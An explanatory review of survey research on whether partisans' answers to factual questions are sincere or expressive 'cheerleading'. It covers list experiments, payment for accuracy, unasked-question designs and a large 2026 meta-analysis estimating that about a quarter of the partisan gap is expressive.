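In *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, Berinsky (2017) examined whether Republicans meant it when they said that Obama was a Muslim, and whether Democrats meant it when they said that members of the federal government had known about the September 11 attacks in advance. In slides for a talk, Berinsky (2018) reports that 25 percent of respondents said Obama was a Muslim and another 25 percent were unsure. Asked whether federal officials had assisted in the attacks or let them happen in order to start a war, 18 percent said yes and 18 percent were unsure.

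Berinsky's experiments included requests for honesty and list experiments, which hide each person's answer from the researchers. All gave null results. He concluded that there was very little expressive responding on these rumors, though somewhat more among Democrats than Republicans.

A null result could mean that people believe the rumors, or that the request was too weak to change their answers. Prior and colleagues' message about accuracy did change answers, cutting partisan bias on economic questions by about two thirds. But people may feel less attached to an answer about unemployment than to an insult aimed at a president they dislike.

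People can also believe a rumor in a looser sense. *Why fake news works*, an article in The Week about Berinsky's study, compares political rumors to scripture, which some believers take literally and others read as allegory. A Republican who thinks "Obama is a Muslim" is true in spirit might keep saying it after being asked to answer honestly, because he doesn't consider it a lie.

Research on the 2020 election agrees with Berinsky's findings. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, used data from people surveyed eight times during and after the campaign. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, an announcement from CCPP, the Northwestern University center that Nisbet directs, says that people do believe them. Asking respondents to answer honestly has not reduced claims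 that the election was stolen either. Malka and Adelman judge the evidence for insincere answers to divisive political questions limited and ambiguous.

Three experiments have randomly assigned some people to be asked for accurate answers and others to be paid for them. In two, an experiment by Bullock and colleagues and a 2008 survey by Prior and colleagues, payment reduced partisan bias no more than the request did. In the third, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether news headlines were accurate, and payment reduced partisan bias substantially more than the request did.

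The third result has two possible explanations. Money may simply be a stronger reason to be honest than a request is. It may also give respondents more reason to check a headline online, which is easy to do, or to work out which headlines the researchers consider accurate. Either explanation could also account for the pooled results, in which payment narrows the partisan gap about three times as much as requests do.

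### Hiding the answer in a list

A list experiment asks respondents only how many statements on a list they agree with. Suppose one random group sees four harmless statements and agrees with 2.0 on average, while another sees the same four plus "Barack Obama is a Muslim" and agrees with 2.2. The difference implies that about 20 percent agree with the added statement, though researchers can't tell which respondents do. If 25 percent agree when asked directly, the extra five percentage points may be expressive responding.

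If a respondent agreed with every statement on the list, or with none, the count would reveal her answer about the rumor. Researchers therefore choose the other statements to include pairs that few people would accept together. Statements that resemble the rumor too closely may make respondents think about extra political considerations, while unrelated ones can make it obvious which statement the researchers care about.

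List experiments are also imprecise. If each group in the example has 500 people and the counts have a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error on the 20 percent is about 12 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for a direct question put to all 1,000 people. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a five-point difference.

This helps to explain why no list experiment on American partisans has found clear evidence of expressive responding. Another possible reason is that the method deals with embarrassment better than with cheering. It protects a Republican who is afraid to look disloyal, but one who enjoys calling Obama a Muslim can still add one to his count. The method may not completely remove outside pressure either. Karpowitz and colleagues (2023) found that the interviewer's race still affected answers to list experiments in face-to-face surveys,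 though it may also have brought different considerations to mind.

### Asking the unasked question

If nobody has asked Ellen, the Ohio Democrat, what she thinks of Reagan, she may express her disapproval by saying that unemployment has risen. Psychologists call this response substitution, which means answering the question one would like to be asked instead of the one on the page. If the interviewer asked about Reagan first, she could express her disapproval in that answer and then answer honestly about unemployment. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), compare response substitution to rating a meal with excellent food and abysmal service. Some diners who can rate only the food will mark it down because of the service, but they have less reason to if they can rate the service first.

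Omer Yair and Gregory Huber applied this approach to partisan bias in 2020, using questions about potential dating partners. A Democrat who dislikes a Republican's politics might rate him low on something unrelated, and letting her state her objection first should make that rating fairer. Their analysis emphasized particular subgroups, but a later reanalysis that combined all their respondents found little sign of expressive responding.

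Graham and Yair found a clearer effect when they asked people to classify statements as fact or opinion. "Barack Obama was born in the United States" is a factual statement because evidence can confirm or refute it, while "Abortions should be legal in most cases" is an opinion. People tend to call a statement a fact if they agree with it and an opinion if they don't, so Democrats and Republicans classify the same statements differently.

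The researchers ran two experiments in the United States in 2021 and two in Israel in 2022, with 10,614 respondents in all. The control groups only classified the statements. The treatment groups first said whether they agreed with each statement or whether it was accurate, then classified it. In Israel, the researchers compared voters for Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc with voters for the rival bloc then in government.

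The added question narrowed the gap in all four experiments, and the reduction was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding inflated the gap by about 50 to 60 percent in the United States and 30 percent in Israel. These percentages are relative to the smaller gap that remained with the added question. As a share of the original gap, which allows comparison with the payment studies, the reduction was somewhat over a third in the United States and a little under a quarter in Israel.

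Graham and Yair had expected the added question to make people classify the statements more accurately as well, but there was no significant improvement. They explain this by the question's opposite effects on two kinds of respondent. A Republican may know that the statement about Obama's birthplace is factual but call it an opinion to show that he rejects it. The added question lets him show this another way, so he classifies the statement correctly. A Democrat may call the statement factual only because she agrees with it. Once she has said that she agrees, she may classify it wrongly. They call the first case hidden knowledge and the second hidden ignorance.

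Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of Republicans and 90 percent of Democrats classify the statement correctly without the added question, and that 65 and 85 percent do with it. The partisan gap falls by a third, from 30 points to 20, but average accuracy stays at 75 percent. So a smaller gap doesn't mean that people know more than they admitted. This may also help explain why paying for answers often leaves accuracy unchanged.

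One objection is that the added question primes respondents by bringing to mind considerations they would otherwise have ignored. Someone who has just thought about whether Obama was born in the United States may classify the statement differently for that reason alone. Graham and Yair reply that the instructions and the classification question already referred extensively to agreement and disagreement, so the added question introduced little new.

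The added question may simply clarify the task, and this is harder to rule out. Some people may think that "fact" means "true statement". When they are asked first whether a statement is accurate and then whether it is a fact or an opinion, they can see that the two questions differ. Answers given without the added question would then reflect misunderstanding rather than loyalty. Yair and Huber, and also Graham and Yair, argue from additional analyses of their data that this did not drive their results. A more convincing test would explain the distinction to a third group without letting them say whether they agree with the statements.

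Graham and Yair also found that the wording of the added question matters. People classified opinions more accurately after saying whether they agreed with each one than after saying whether it was accurate. For factual statements, the pattern was reversed. If people only needed to vent, either question should have worked about equally well. The researchers take this to mean that the added question must match what respondents want to express. But a well-matched question might also make the task clearer, so the objection about clarification remains.

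The right question is evidently hard to find. Of the five published articles that use this method, only Graham and Yair's shows consistent evidence of expressive responding in the reanalysis. In an experiment by James Fahey (2023), the added question made answers significantly more favorable to the respondents' party.

### Comparing questions that people already answer

Researchers can also look for partisanship in ordinary polls. In *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) examined daily Gallup surveys from 2008 to 2018. These included questions about people's own money, such as whether they could afford a major purchase, and about the national economy. Answers about the economy were much more closely tied to whether the respondent's party held the presidency than answers about their own money were.

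Gallup also changed its survey in January 2013. Until then, it had asked each day's 1,000 respondents about both their finances and their health. Afterwards, it asked half of them about their health and the other half about their finances. Zilinsky and Bisbee predicted that the financial answers would become more partisan without the health questions, and their results support this.

This approach cannot show that anyone was insincere. People know their own bank balance, but their answers about the nation may be honest partisan guesses. Zilinsky and Bisbee acknowledge that their data cannot separate cheerleading from sincere inferences that favor a person's party.

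### What each design requires

The photograph and voting-record studies provide the best evidence of deliberate misreporting, but their designs are the hardest to apply to new topics because they need a known answer or an outside record. Designs that need neither could be used more widely, including for questions about AI catastrophe, though they depend more on assumptions about how respondents react.

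| Design | Needs a known correct answer? | Needs an outside record? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | Yes, by the time of payment | No | People don't look answers up or guess what the researchers believe |
| Implausible beliefs | Yes, and it must be obvious | No | Nobody could sincerely give the wrong answer |
| External records | No | Yes, of each respondent's behavior | People remember what they did and understand the question as intended |
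| Requests and pledges | No | No | The request is strong enough to change an expressive answer |
| List experiments | No | No | Hiding the answer removes the reason to misreport, and the other statements don't influence it |
| Unasked questions | No | No | The added question lets people express what they want to say without priming them or clarifying the task |
| Comparing existing questions | No | No | Answers differ because some questions bring party loyalty to mind more than others, not because people know less about some topics |

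## How much of the partisan gap is expressive?

About a quarter of the partisan gap is expressive on average, according to the largest analysis so far. Matthew Graham, who ran the fact-or-opinion experiments with Omer Yair, published it in the *American Political Science Review* in 2026. He pooled 44 U.S. studies from 25 articles and preprints, with about 71,000 respondents. The studies include 52 treatments, such as a payment or a request for honesty, and 242 questions, counting each question once for every study it appeared in.

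### Putting 44 studies on one scale

Graham obtained the studies' raw data, about 250,000 answers, and applied the same scoring and calculation to every study. An ordinary meta-analysis would average the reported results, but these are hard to combine because they measure different things. Prior and colleagues compared two kinds of error, while Bullock and colleagues measured the distance between the parties' average answers. Reported results also depend on which respondents each team chose to emphasize. Using a common method can change a study's conclusion, as it did for Yair and Huber's experiments on dating partners.

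He scored each answer from 0 for the most Democratic option to 1 for the most Republican. For the 1988 question about unemployment under Reagan, "much worse" would be 0 and "much better" would be 1. The gap that Bartels reported on that question, 0.715 on a scale two units long, becomes 0.36. For each study, Graham then fitted the equation

answer = a + g × Republican + m × treated + d × Republican × treated

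where "Republican" is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats, and "treated" is 1 for people who received the payment, request or other treatment. The partisan gap without treatment is g, and d is the amount by which treatment changes it. If g is 0.19 and d is −0.05, the gap under treatment is 0.14.

Graham calculated a second measure, which scores each answer from −1 (least favorable to the respondent's own party) to 1 (most favorable). If Republicans average r on the 0 to 1 scale and Democrats average d, their scores on the second measure are 2r − 1 and 1 − 2d. With equal numbers of each party, the average of the two is r − d, which is the partisan gap. With unequal numbers, the measures can differ. Suppose r is 0.7 and d is 0.5, so that Republicans score 0.4 and Democrats 0. A group split evenly between the parties averages 0.20, but a group that is 60 percent Republican averages 0.24, even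 though each party's answers are the same. Unlike the partisan gap, the second measure works for studies of a single party. In practice, the two measures gave almost the same overall result.

The photograph studies have no treated group, so Graham had to assume what one would show. He supposed that nobody sincerely thinks the smaller crowd is larger, so honest answers would show no gap. On this assumption, the whole gap of 0.11 between Republicans and Democrats in the 2017 study is expressive. Payment studies don't require this assumption, but it has little effect on the average because only two of the pooled studies use photographs.

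Graham combined the studies with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from one study to the next. This gives the studies more equal weight than assuming one common effect would. Under that assumption, a study with a standard error of 0.01 would count 16 times as much as one with a standard error of 0.04. Given the variation Graham found between studies, it counts only about 2.5 times as much.

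### The average and the variation around it

Democrats and Republicans differ by about 19 percent of the scale without treatment and about 14 percent with it. The estimated reduction is 4.7 percent of the scale, with a standard error of 0.7, so treatment plausibly removes between about a sixth and a third of the gap on average.

Individual studies vary much more than that. Of the 48 estimated effects on the partisan gap, 39 are reductions and 20 are statistically significant, where chance alone would produce two or three. The largest reductions are between 0.10 and 0.15. Graham estimates that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.030, which implies that most treatments have effects between a reduction of 0.11 and a very slight increase.

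Part of this variation follows the technique.

| Technique | Number in the pool | Average cut in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | 23 treatments | About 0.06, a third of the gap |
| Requests and pledges | 9 studies | About 0.02 |
| Unasked questions | 12 studies | About 0.02 |
| List experiments | A few studies | No evidence of a cut |
| Photographs and voting records | A few studies | Large, but on very few topics |

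Requests for honesty or accuracy and unasked questions both have average effects near 0.02, but the requests have a similarly small effect in nearly every study, while the effects of unasked questions vary a good deal.

The kind of sample seems to matter less. The reductions were similar in the 16 studies on Mechanical Turk, the 8 by YouGov and the 5 that drew respondents at random from a defined population. This is reassuring, since over a third of the studies used Mechanical Turk, whose workers are not typical Americans. The answer format also made no detectable difference, but the estimates for sliders and open-ended numbers are too imprecise to establish any reduction. Most surveys that ask for a probability use one of those two formats.

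Treatment cut the second measure by nearly a third among white respondents (by 0.057, from a baseline of 0.186) but by less than a tenth among Black respondents (by 0.019, from 0.279). The difference between the two cuts is statistically significant, but it is one of many comparisons Graham made, so it may be due to chance. Treatment also removed a larger share of the gap among people under 35 (a third) than among those over 55 (a sixth), though the sizes of the cuts were not clearly different.

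Graham also compares the parties question by question. Across the 242 questions, the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's correlate at 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it, so when Democrats lean toward one end of the scale, Republicans usually do too. He concludes that expressive responding is a modest part of partisan bias, and that partisan bias is a modest part of what people believe.

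The correlation is weak support for the second half of that conclusion, because it would be 1 even if Republicans scored exactly 0.30 higher than Democrats on every question, which would be a very large gap. It does show that the two parties' answers respond to many of the same things, such as whether unemployment actually rose. The figures of 19 and 14 percent are more informative about the distance between the parties.

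### Why the first experiments found more

A quarter is far below the 55 to 80 percent that Bullock and colleagues reported. It also conflicts with the review by Bullock and Lenz, who found that six of nine early experiments had cut the gap by at least half. They suggested that 50 percent might be a lower bound for questions like these.

Most of the discrepancy disappears when the cuts are expressed in scale points instead of percentages.

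| | Gap without payment | Cut from payment | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 and 2008 | 0.115 | 0.054 | 47% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| All 23 payment treatments in Graham's pool | About 0.18 | About 0.06 | About 33% |

Prior and colleagues' figures are differences between error rates, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, payment reduced the partisan gap by about the same absolute amount in the early experiments as it has on average since. The percentage reductions were larger in the early experiments mainly because the gaps were smaller to begin with.

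Differences in technique explain some of the remaining variation in the estimates. Payment alone cuts the gap by a third, but the overall reduction is a quarter because the pooled estimate also includes requests for accuracy, chances to answer unasked questions, and list experiments. The 80 percent figure comes from a treatment that paid for "don't know" as well as for correct answers.

Bullock and colleagues left out questions without a detectable gap, but this does not by itself exaggerate the percentage cut in the partisan gap. If a question has no gap in either group, including it lowers the average gap and the average cut in the same proportion, so the percentage doesn't change. Selection exaggerates the percentage only when some of the chosen gaps were large by chance. That may have happened in 2008, but it is less likely in 2012, when the researchers chose the questions from an opening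 round before the treatments. Nobody has measured how much difference selection made.

Other explanations are conjecture. The early experiments asked mostly about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and cheering may make up more of the gap on those topics than on others. The parties' sincere beliefs may also have moved further apart since 2008, which would widen the gap without increasing the part that payment removes. The early percentages were also very uncertain. Given Prior and colleagues' standard error, payment could have removed almost none of the bias or about nine tenths of it.

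### Topic and technique

Graham sorted the questions into 18 topics. The evidence of expressive responding is strongest for economic conditions, guns, immigration, recent news headlines, presidents' popularity and age, and how people voted. It is weakest for COVID-19, the makeup of the two parties, and dating preferences. For the other topics, the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

The studies can't show that people cheer about the economy but are sincere about COVID-19, because studies of different topics also tend to use different techniques. Of the 44 studies, 29 cover a single topic, and only four use more than one of the main techniques. All the evidence on dating preferences comes from Yair and Huber, who used unasked questions. If their added question failed to reduce the gap, people's preferences may be sincere, or the question may not have let them say what they wanted.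 Similarly, all the evidence on how people voted comes from the Florida study, whose method can't be applied to immigration.

In the headline studies, payment may work partly by getting people to check the headlines online. To separate the possible explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several techniques and ask everyone the same questions. Graham doubts that this will often be possible, because most techniques suit only certain topics.

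Results can also differ within a topic. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports on another study by Graham, which suggests that Democrats and Republicans may have sincerely held different views of the economy after the 2024 election. So the average may be a poor guide to a particular year, even for the economy, where the pooled evidence is among the strongest.

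### Is a quarter too low or too high?

Paying people for accurate answers, or just asking for them, probably doesn't eliminate all expressive responding, so these methods probably underestimate how much of the partisan gap is expressive. Bullock and colleagues called their estimates a lower bound because their payments were small, and a polite request is even easier to ignore than a small payment.

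The lower-bound argument works only if the treatments do nothing except reduce expressive responding. If paid respondents look up answers, the gap shrinks for a different reason. Suppose a share s of each party looks up the correct answer and everyone else answers as before. The looked-up answers are identical for both parties, so

new gap = (1 − s) × old gap

If 5 percent of respondents look up the answers, a partisan gap of 0.19 falls to 0.18. About a third would have to look them up to produce the whole reduction found in payment studies, which is hard to believe in experiments with 20-second time limits.

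Respondents who look up answers distort a study of one party more than a comparison of two. Suppose Republicans average 0.7 and Democrats 0.5, and the correct answer is 0. If a tenth of each party looks it up, the averages fall to 0.63 and 0.45, and the gap narrows only from 0.20 to 0.18. But a researcher who surveyed only Republicans would see their score on the second measure fall from 0.40 to 0.26, and might mistake that drop for a large amount of cheerleading.

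Paid respondents might also give the answer they think the researchers want. If they do, payment should have a larger effect when the correct answer favors Democrats, because many people assume that professors are liberal. Bullock and Lenz checked the questions in Bullock and colleagues' experiments and found that payment had a larger effect when the correct answer favored Republicans. They add that Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood found a similar pattern. This makes it unlikely that respondents were giving liberal answers just for the money.

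Payment reduces the partisan gap by a third, while requests for accuracy reduce it by 0.02, only about a tenth of the average gap. If payment does more only because requests are weak, a third is the better estimate of the expressive share, and the true share may be higher. If the side effects of payment explain the difference, a tenth may be closer to the truth.

Unpublished results could lower the estimate further. When Bullock and Lenz reviewed the research in 2019, they knew of two list experiments on partisan cheerleading, both about whether Obama was a Muslim. In Berinsky's, 44 percent of Republicans said he was when asked directly, while the list implied that 37 percent believed it. That would make about 7 percent of Republicans cheerleaders, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The other experiment, by Brendan Nyhan, found no cheerleading but had not been published,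 so only the larger estimate was available in journals. Graham's pool includes a list experiment from a 2020 article by Nyhan, apparently the same one.

Nobody knows how many other null results are missing. As a rough guide, if researchers had abandoned 12 treatments that had no effect, adding them to the 48 in the pool would lower a simple average from 0.047 to 0.038, or from a quarter of the gap to a fifth. Null results from small studies are the most likely to go unpublished, and a random-effects model gives published small studies more weight than a simpler model would.

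The problem may not be severe. More than half of the 48 effects are not statistically significant, yet they were published or circulated. A null result is also interesting in this field because it suggests that people mean what they say, and Berinsky built an article around one.

The average expressive share of the partisan gap is uncertain, but it is probably between a tenth and a half. A quarter is a reasonable estimate for a factual question that nobody has studied, though it could be badly wrong for any particular question.

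### How large are ordinary gaps?

Researchers who study expressive responding choose questions on which they expect the parties to disagree. For a broader picture, *A Gap in Our Understanding?* (Roush and Sood, 2022) assembled 187 factual questions with some partisan relevance from 47 surveys conducted between 1986 and 2016. Roush and Sood compared the shares of Democrats and Republicans who answered correctly, using only answers given without payment or any other treatment.

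The average gap was 6.5 percentage points and the median was 4.6. Fewer than a third of the gaps exceeded 10 points, though the largest was 49. On 28 percent of the questions, people were less likely than their opponents to know a fact that favored their own side. Counting those gaps as positive raises the average to 9.2 points. These numbers may overstate the typical gap because, as Roush and Sood point out, many of the questions came from researchers who looked for gaps where they expected to find them.

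A gap of 6.5 points can't be compared directly with Graham's 19 percent. Suppose the true unemployment rate is 5 percent, and 40 percent of each party knows it. If the other Democrats all say 8 percent and the other Republicans all say 3 percent, the gap in correct answers is zero, although the parties are far apart. Counting correct answers misses this disagreement, but Graham's scale captures it.

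Roush and Sood also found that vague answer options, such as "got better" and "stayed about the same", added about 6.5 points to the absolute gap. They imagine two experts who both know that unemployment rose from 4.0 to 4.2 percent under a Republican president. The Democrat says it got worse, and the Republican says it stayed about the same. Neither is lying or misinformed, but an analyst would record a difference in knowledge. The American National Election Studies, the source of Bartels's figures, use many such questions, which may help explain why political scientists came to think partisan gaps were large.

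Roush and Sood conclude that knowledge gaps come more from motivated responding than from real differences in knowledge. Their survey data cannot establish this, because no respondent received a treatment that might have changed their answers, and in Graham's pool most of the gap remains after treatment. *A Measurement Gap?* (2025) provides more direct evidence that question design matters, finding that partisan gaps were roughly 40 percent smaller on scales without the design features that inflate them. It attributes most of the excess on commercial polls to people who don't know the answer and guess in their party's favor, rather than to people who know it and deliberately choose another.

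## Are unpaid answers lies or biased judgments?

Suppose Ellen, the Ohio Democrat, says unemployment has gotten "worse" when nobody pays her, but would have said "better" for a dollar. Payment could have changed her answer in several ways, most of which don't imply that her unpaid answer was a lie.

| What payment does | Why Ellen switches to "better" | Was the unpaid answer a lie? |
|---|---|---|
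| Makes cheering costly | She knew that unemployment had fallen and now admits it | Yes |
| Prompts more even-handed thought | She remembers her cousins as well as the mill | No |
| Makes it worth looking up the answer | She finds the official figure | Unclear, because she has learned something new |
| Rewards agreement with the researchers | She still thinks "worse" but expects them to count "better" as correct | No, and the paid answer is the insincere one |

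Researchers can discourage the last two with time limits and precise wording. For example, a question about the official rate published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves less room for dispute over whose figure counts. Misreporting and congenial inference are harder to separate, because payment should narrow the gap in either case. Prior and colleagues suggest another possibility that fits neither label well, which is that many partisans read a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless something motivates them to read it differently.

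### Announcing the payment late

If payment works by making people study the evidence more fairly, it should have less effect when people learn about it only after the evidence has gone. *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (Khanna and Sood, 2017) used this idea in three surveys. The researchers showed people a table of invented crime results for cities with and without a ban on private citizens carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime had fallen in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban (25 percent) and in 21 of the 128 without one (16 percent), so crime was more likely to fall with a ban. A hasty reader would probably conclude the opposite, since the largest number in the table was the 223 cities where crime had risen despite a ban. In the other version, the researchers swapped the column labels, which reversed the result.

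Respondents then had to say, without the table, whether crime was more likely to rise or fall in cities with a ban than in cities without one. A randomly chosen group could earn 10 cents for the correct answer, and learned this only after the table was gone. The figures below combine the first two surveys and cover 1,290 people who passed a short numeracy test.

| Percent correct | Table contradicts their view | Table supports their view | Difference in points |
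|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of concealed carry, unpaid | 42.6 | 54.6 | 12.0 |
| Supporters, paid | 40.1 | 54.0 | 13.9 |
| Opponents of concealed carry, unpaid | 41.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| Opponents, paid | 57.0 | 53.1 | −3.9 |

Payment eliminated the bias among opponents of concealed carry and did not change it among supporters. Khanna and Sood conclude that some of what earlier research took for biased learning is biased reporting. However, the effect of payment may not really differ between the two groups, because its standard error is 9.3 points among opponents and 6.9 among supporters. If we average the two changes, giving more weight to the more precise one, payment reduced the bias by about 5 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. In the third survey, which used only tables that contradicted people's views, payment raised accuracy from 25.6 to 32.5 percent among opponents and left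 it at about 33 percent among supporters.

Because the payment was announced late, respondents can't have studied the table harder for the money, and paid respondents later recalled its numbers no better than unpaid ones. But this doesn't show that opponents of concealed carry were lying when unpaid. Someone who half understood the table might give the answer she likes when she isn't paid, and think again from memory when she is. Paid opponents were right 57 and 53 percent of the time on a question with two options, so many may have been guessing, and payment may just have made their guesses more even-handed. Khanna and Sood acknowledge this possibility and don't try to separate the reasons for the change.

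Their method also works properly only once per person, because after one paid question, respondents may expect payment for the next and think harder from the start.

Another result hints at misreporting. When respondents rated how convincing and well done the study was on a scale from 0 to 10, those who weren't paid rated it only 0.08 points higher if they liked its result than if they didn't. With payment, the difference was 0.42, although the increase could be due to chance. People who were paid to report an unwelcome result accurately may have objected to the study instead, much as respondents do when researchers add a question about the opinion they want to express.

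### Watching where people look for information

People who want to be accurate should also be more willing to consult sources that don't share their politics. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, paid some respondents for correct answers and let everyone search for information before answering each question. The sources included partisan, expert and mainstream outlets, according to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab. Payment modestly narrowed the partisan gap in answers but had no effect on the gap in where people looked.

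Graham thinks this makes misreporting the more plausible explanation for the part that payment removed. If payment had made people reason more fairly, he would expect them to change their sources somewhat. But a Republican who sincerely trusts Fox News has no reason to stop choosing it when accuracy pays. The experiment also couldn't measure what people recalled. Ellen's bias came from remembering the mill and forgetting her cousins, which her choice of website would not reveal.

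Most of the gap remained after payment, and Peterson and Iyengar interpret what remained as genuine disagreement. In PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, Peterson cautioned that gaps might shrink more on topics where being wrong has serious consequences. He and Iyengar studied one such topic, COVID-19, in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* (2022). In their July 2020 survey, payment did not narrow the partisan gap on facts about the virus. The gap was smaller among people who worried about catching it, as we would expect if fear makes people care more about accuracy. But it was larger among the elderly, who were in the most danger.

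### Stronger partisans and better-educated ones

Graham's pooled data allow a different kind of test. Both theories predict that payment and other treatments will have larger effects on strong partisans and on educated people. Strong partisans should enjoy cheering more and feel more pressure to reason toward their party's answer. Education should make both easier, since people need to know which answer favors their party before they can lean toward it.

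The data support neither prediction. Treatments cut the gap by 0.032 of the scale among independents who lean toward a party, 0.041 among weak partisans and 0.049 among strong partisans. This order matches the prediction, but the difference between leaners and strong partisans could be due to chance. Strong partisans also start further apart, so the treatments removed about a fifth of the gap in both of those groups. For education, the order is the opposite of the one predicted. The cut was 0.058 among people with a high school education or less and 0.044 among those with graduate degrees, though this difference could also be due to chance.

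Graham calls the result on partisan strength a poor showing for both theories. But the model that Bullock and colleagues used for payment experiments doesn't clearly predict that the effect will grow with partisanship. Suppose three Democrats all think there is a 30 percent chance that "worse" is correct. In the model, each of them says "worse" if her taste for cheering, c, reaches a threshold, which is 0.4 without payment and 0.8 with a payment of I = 1.

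| Taste for cheering | Unpaid answer | Paid answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Better | Better |
| 0.5 | Worse | Worse becomes better |
| 1.0 | Worse | Worse |

Only the moderate cheerleader changes her answer when offered payment for accuracy. The most devoted one lies with or without the offer, so researchers would mistake her for a sincere believer. If many strong partisans are like her, small payments could have the same effect on them as on weak partisans, or even less.

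Education is also a rough measure of the knowledge that cheering requires, because a person can have a graduate degree and little interest in politics. Studies that measured political knowledge or attention directly, such as Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey and the Florida voting study, did find the expected pattern.

### Guesses and confidence

Some answers that look like lies or convictions are guesses. *A Measurement Gap?* cites an analysis of 180 media polls, in which fewer than 9 percent of surveys offered a "don't know" option and 168 questions treated a matter of fact as a matter of opinion. The working paper tests what happens when pollsters stop encouraging people to guess.

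One experiment gave some people a "don't know" option and instructions that discouraged guessing, and gave others typical poll questions. The share of correct answers was 17 percentage points lower in the first group among respondents whose party benefited from the correct answer, but the same in both groups among respondents whose party it hurt. This is good evidence of partisan guessing, because if people had been guessing at random, correct answers should have become rarer among both kinds of respondents. The correct answers that disappeared were lucky guesses in favor of the respondent's own party.

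People also use hints in the question. In a 2012 survey of about 2,000 people, the researchers asked whether unemployment had risen or fallen since the 2010 elections. They described those elections to some respondents as when Republicans regained control of Congress, and to others as when Democrats kept the Senate. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say correctly that unemployment had fallen, by 4 points if the question mentioned Republicans and by 20 points if it mentioned Democrats. Like the reference to President Bush in Prior and colleagues' survey, either description could help people guess or encourage them to cheer for their party.

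The working paper's other method counts only confident answers as knowledge. Respondents rated claims such as "Barack Obama was born in the US" from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true), and only a 10 for a true claim or a 0 for a false one counted as correct. The partisan gap in correct answers was 10 points with this scoring, compared with 22 points on the best multiple-choice version of the questions.

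Strict scoring can shrink a gap even when unsure answers are no more partisan than confident ones, so that result doesn't establish that half of the remaining gap came from people who weren't sure. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans answer correctly, and half of the correct answers in each party are fully confident. Counting only the fully confident answers leaves 30 and 19 percent, so the gap falls from 22 to 11 points.

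In a second survey, strict scoring reduced the gap from about 9 points to 2 or less on three of the four questions, but it also left very few correct answers. Between 18 and 30 percent of each group had answered correctly under ordinary scoring, and no more than about 2 percent did under strict scoring. With all four questions combined, the gap did not fall at all. So the experiment with "don't know" is better evidence of guessing than the confidence scores are.

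In their third survey, Khanna and Sood also asked respondents how confident they were in their answers. Only 13 percent of unpaid respondents were certain of their answer about the handgun table, including 10 percent who were certain and wrong. So even when people reasoned toward the conclusion they liked, they were rarely sure of it.

### Unfamiliar claims and news headlines

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, argue that partisan errors are often sincere and confident. They suspected that earlier studies had found a lot of insincerity because those studies asked about well-known facts, which respondents could know and still deny. When a claim is new, people have little besides their worldview to judge it by.

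Researchers took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, summarized each in about the length of a tweet, and altered half of the summaries to state the opposite. In three studies, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged which claims were true. In the first study, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each mistake. The second study raised both amounts to $1.50.

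In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) had people judge 16 news headlines, half of them true. In an earlier test, Democrats had found eight of the headlines more believable, and Republicans the other eight. Some participants could earn up to a dollar, depending on how many headlines they judged correctly.

Both teams measured bias by comparing how often people accepted claims that suited their own side and claims that suited the other. The table gives both teams' results in percentage points.

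| | Bias without payment | Bias with payment | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, Rathje and colleagues, experiment 1 | 24 | 16 | 31% |
| Headlines, Rathje and colleagues, experiment 2 | 22 | 16 | 27% |
| New claims, Stein and colleagues, study 1 | 27 | 18 | 34% |
| New claims, Stein and colleagues, study 2 | 31 | 24 | 22% |

The results are almost the same, so there is no real difference for familiarity to explain. Rathje and colleagues emphasize the roughly 30 percent of the bias that payment removed, while Stein and colleagues emphasize the 66 to 78 percent that remained. A proper test of familiarity would randomly assign old and new claims to similar people under the same payment, which neither team did.

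Familiarity may still affect which answers change. In the headline experiments, payment mainly led people to accept true stories that suited the other party. In experiment 1, the share who called these stories true rose from 38 to 52 percent. Some of these people may have recognized the stories but denied they were true until they were paid for accuracy. In Stein and colleagues' first study, payment also reduced acceptance of false claims that suited people's own side, from 52 to 42 percent.

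This improvement is hard to attribute to honesty alone, because few participants can have known the research. Paid participants may have thought harder or drawn on related facts they half remembered. Some may also have looked up the answers, which Stein and colleagues could not completely rule out.

They may also have asked themselves what a social scientist would believe. If so, payment would have made liberals and conservatives look more alike than they were, and their true disagreement would be larger than the paid answers suggest. The same problem arises with headlines, where participants could answer as they thought a fact-checker would. To address it, Rathje and colleagues told one unpaid group that most people value accuracy and that they would get feedback on their answers. The share who accepted true stories that suited the other party was 35 percent in the control group, 44 percent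 in this group and 49 percent in the paid group, so well over half of the effect appeared without money. But people who expected feedback may still have wanted to match the fact-checkers.

Another of their experiments suggests that motives can affect judgment even when people have a reason to be honest. One group could earn money for identifying headlines their own party would like, and then more for judging accuracy. This group was worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people who could earn money only for accuracy, although both groups lost money by misreporting. But the extra task did not make the group's judgments more partisan, so it may only have distracted them.

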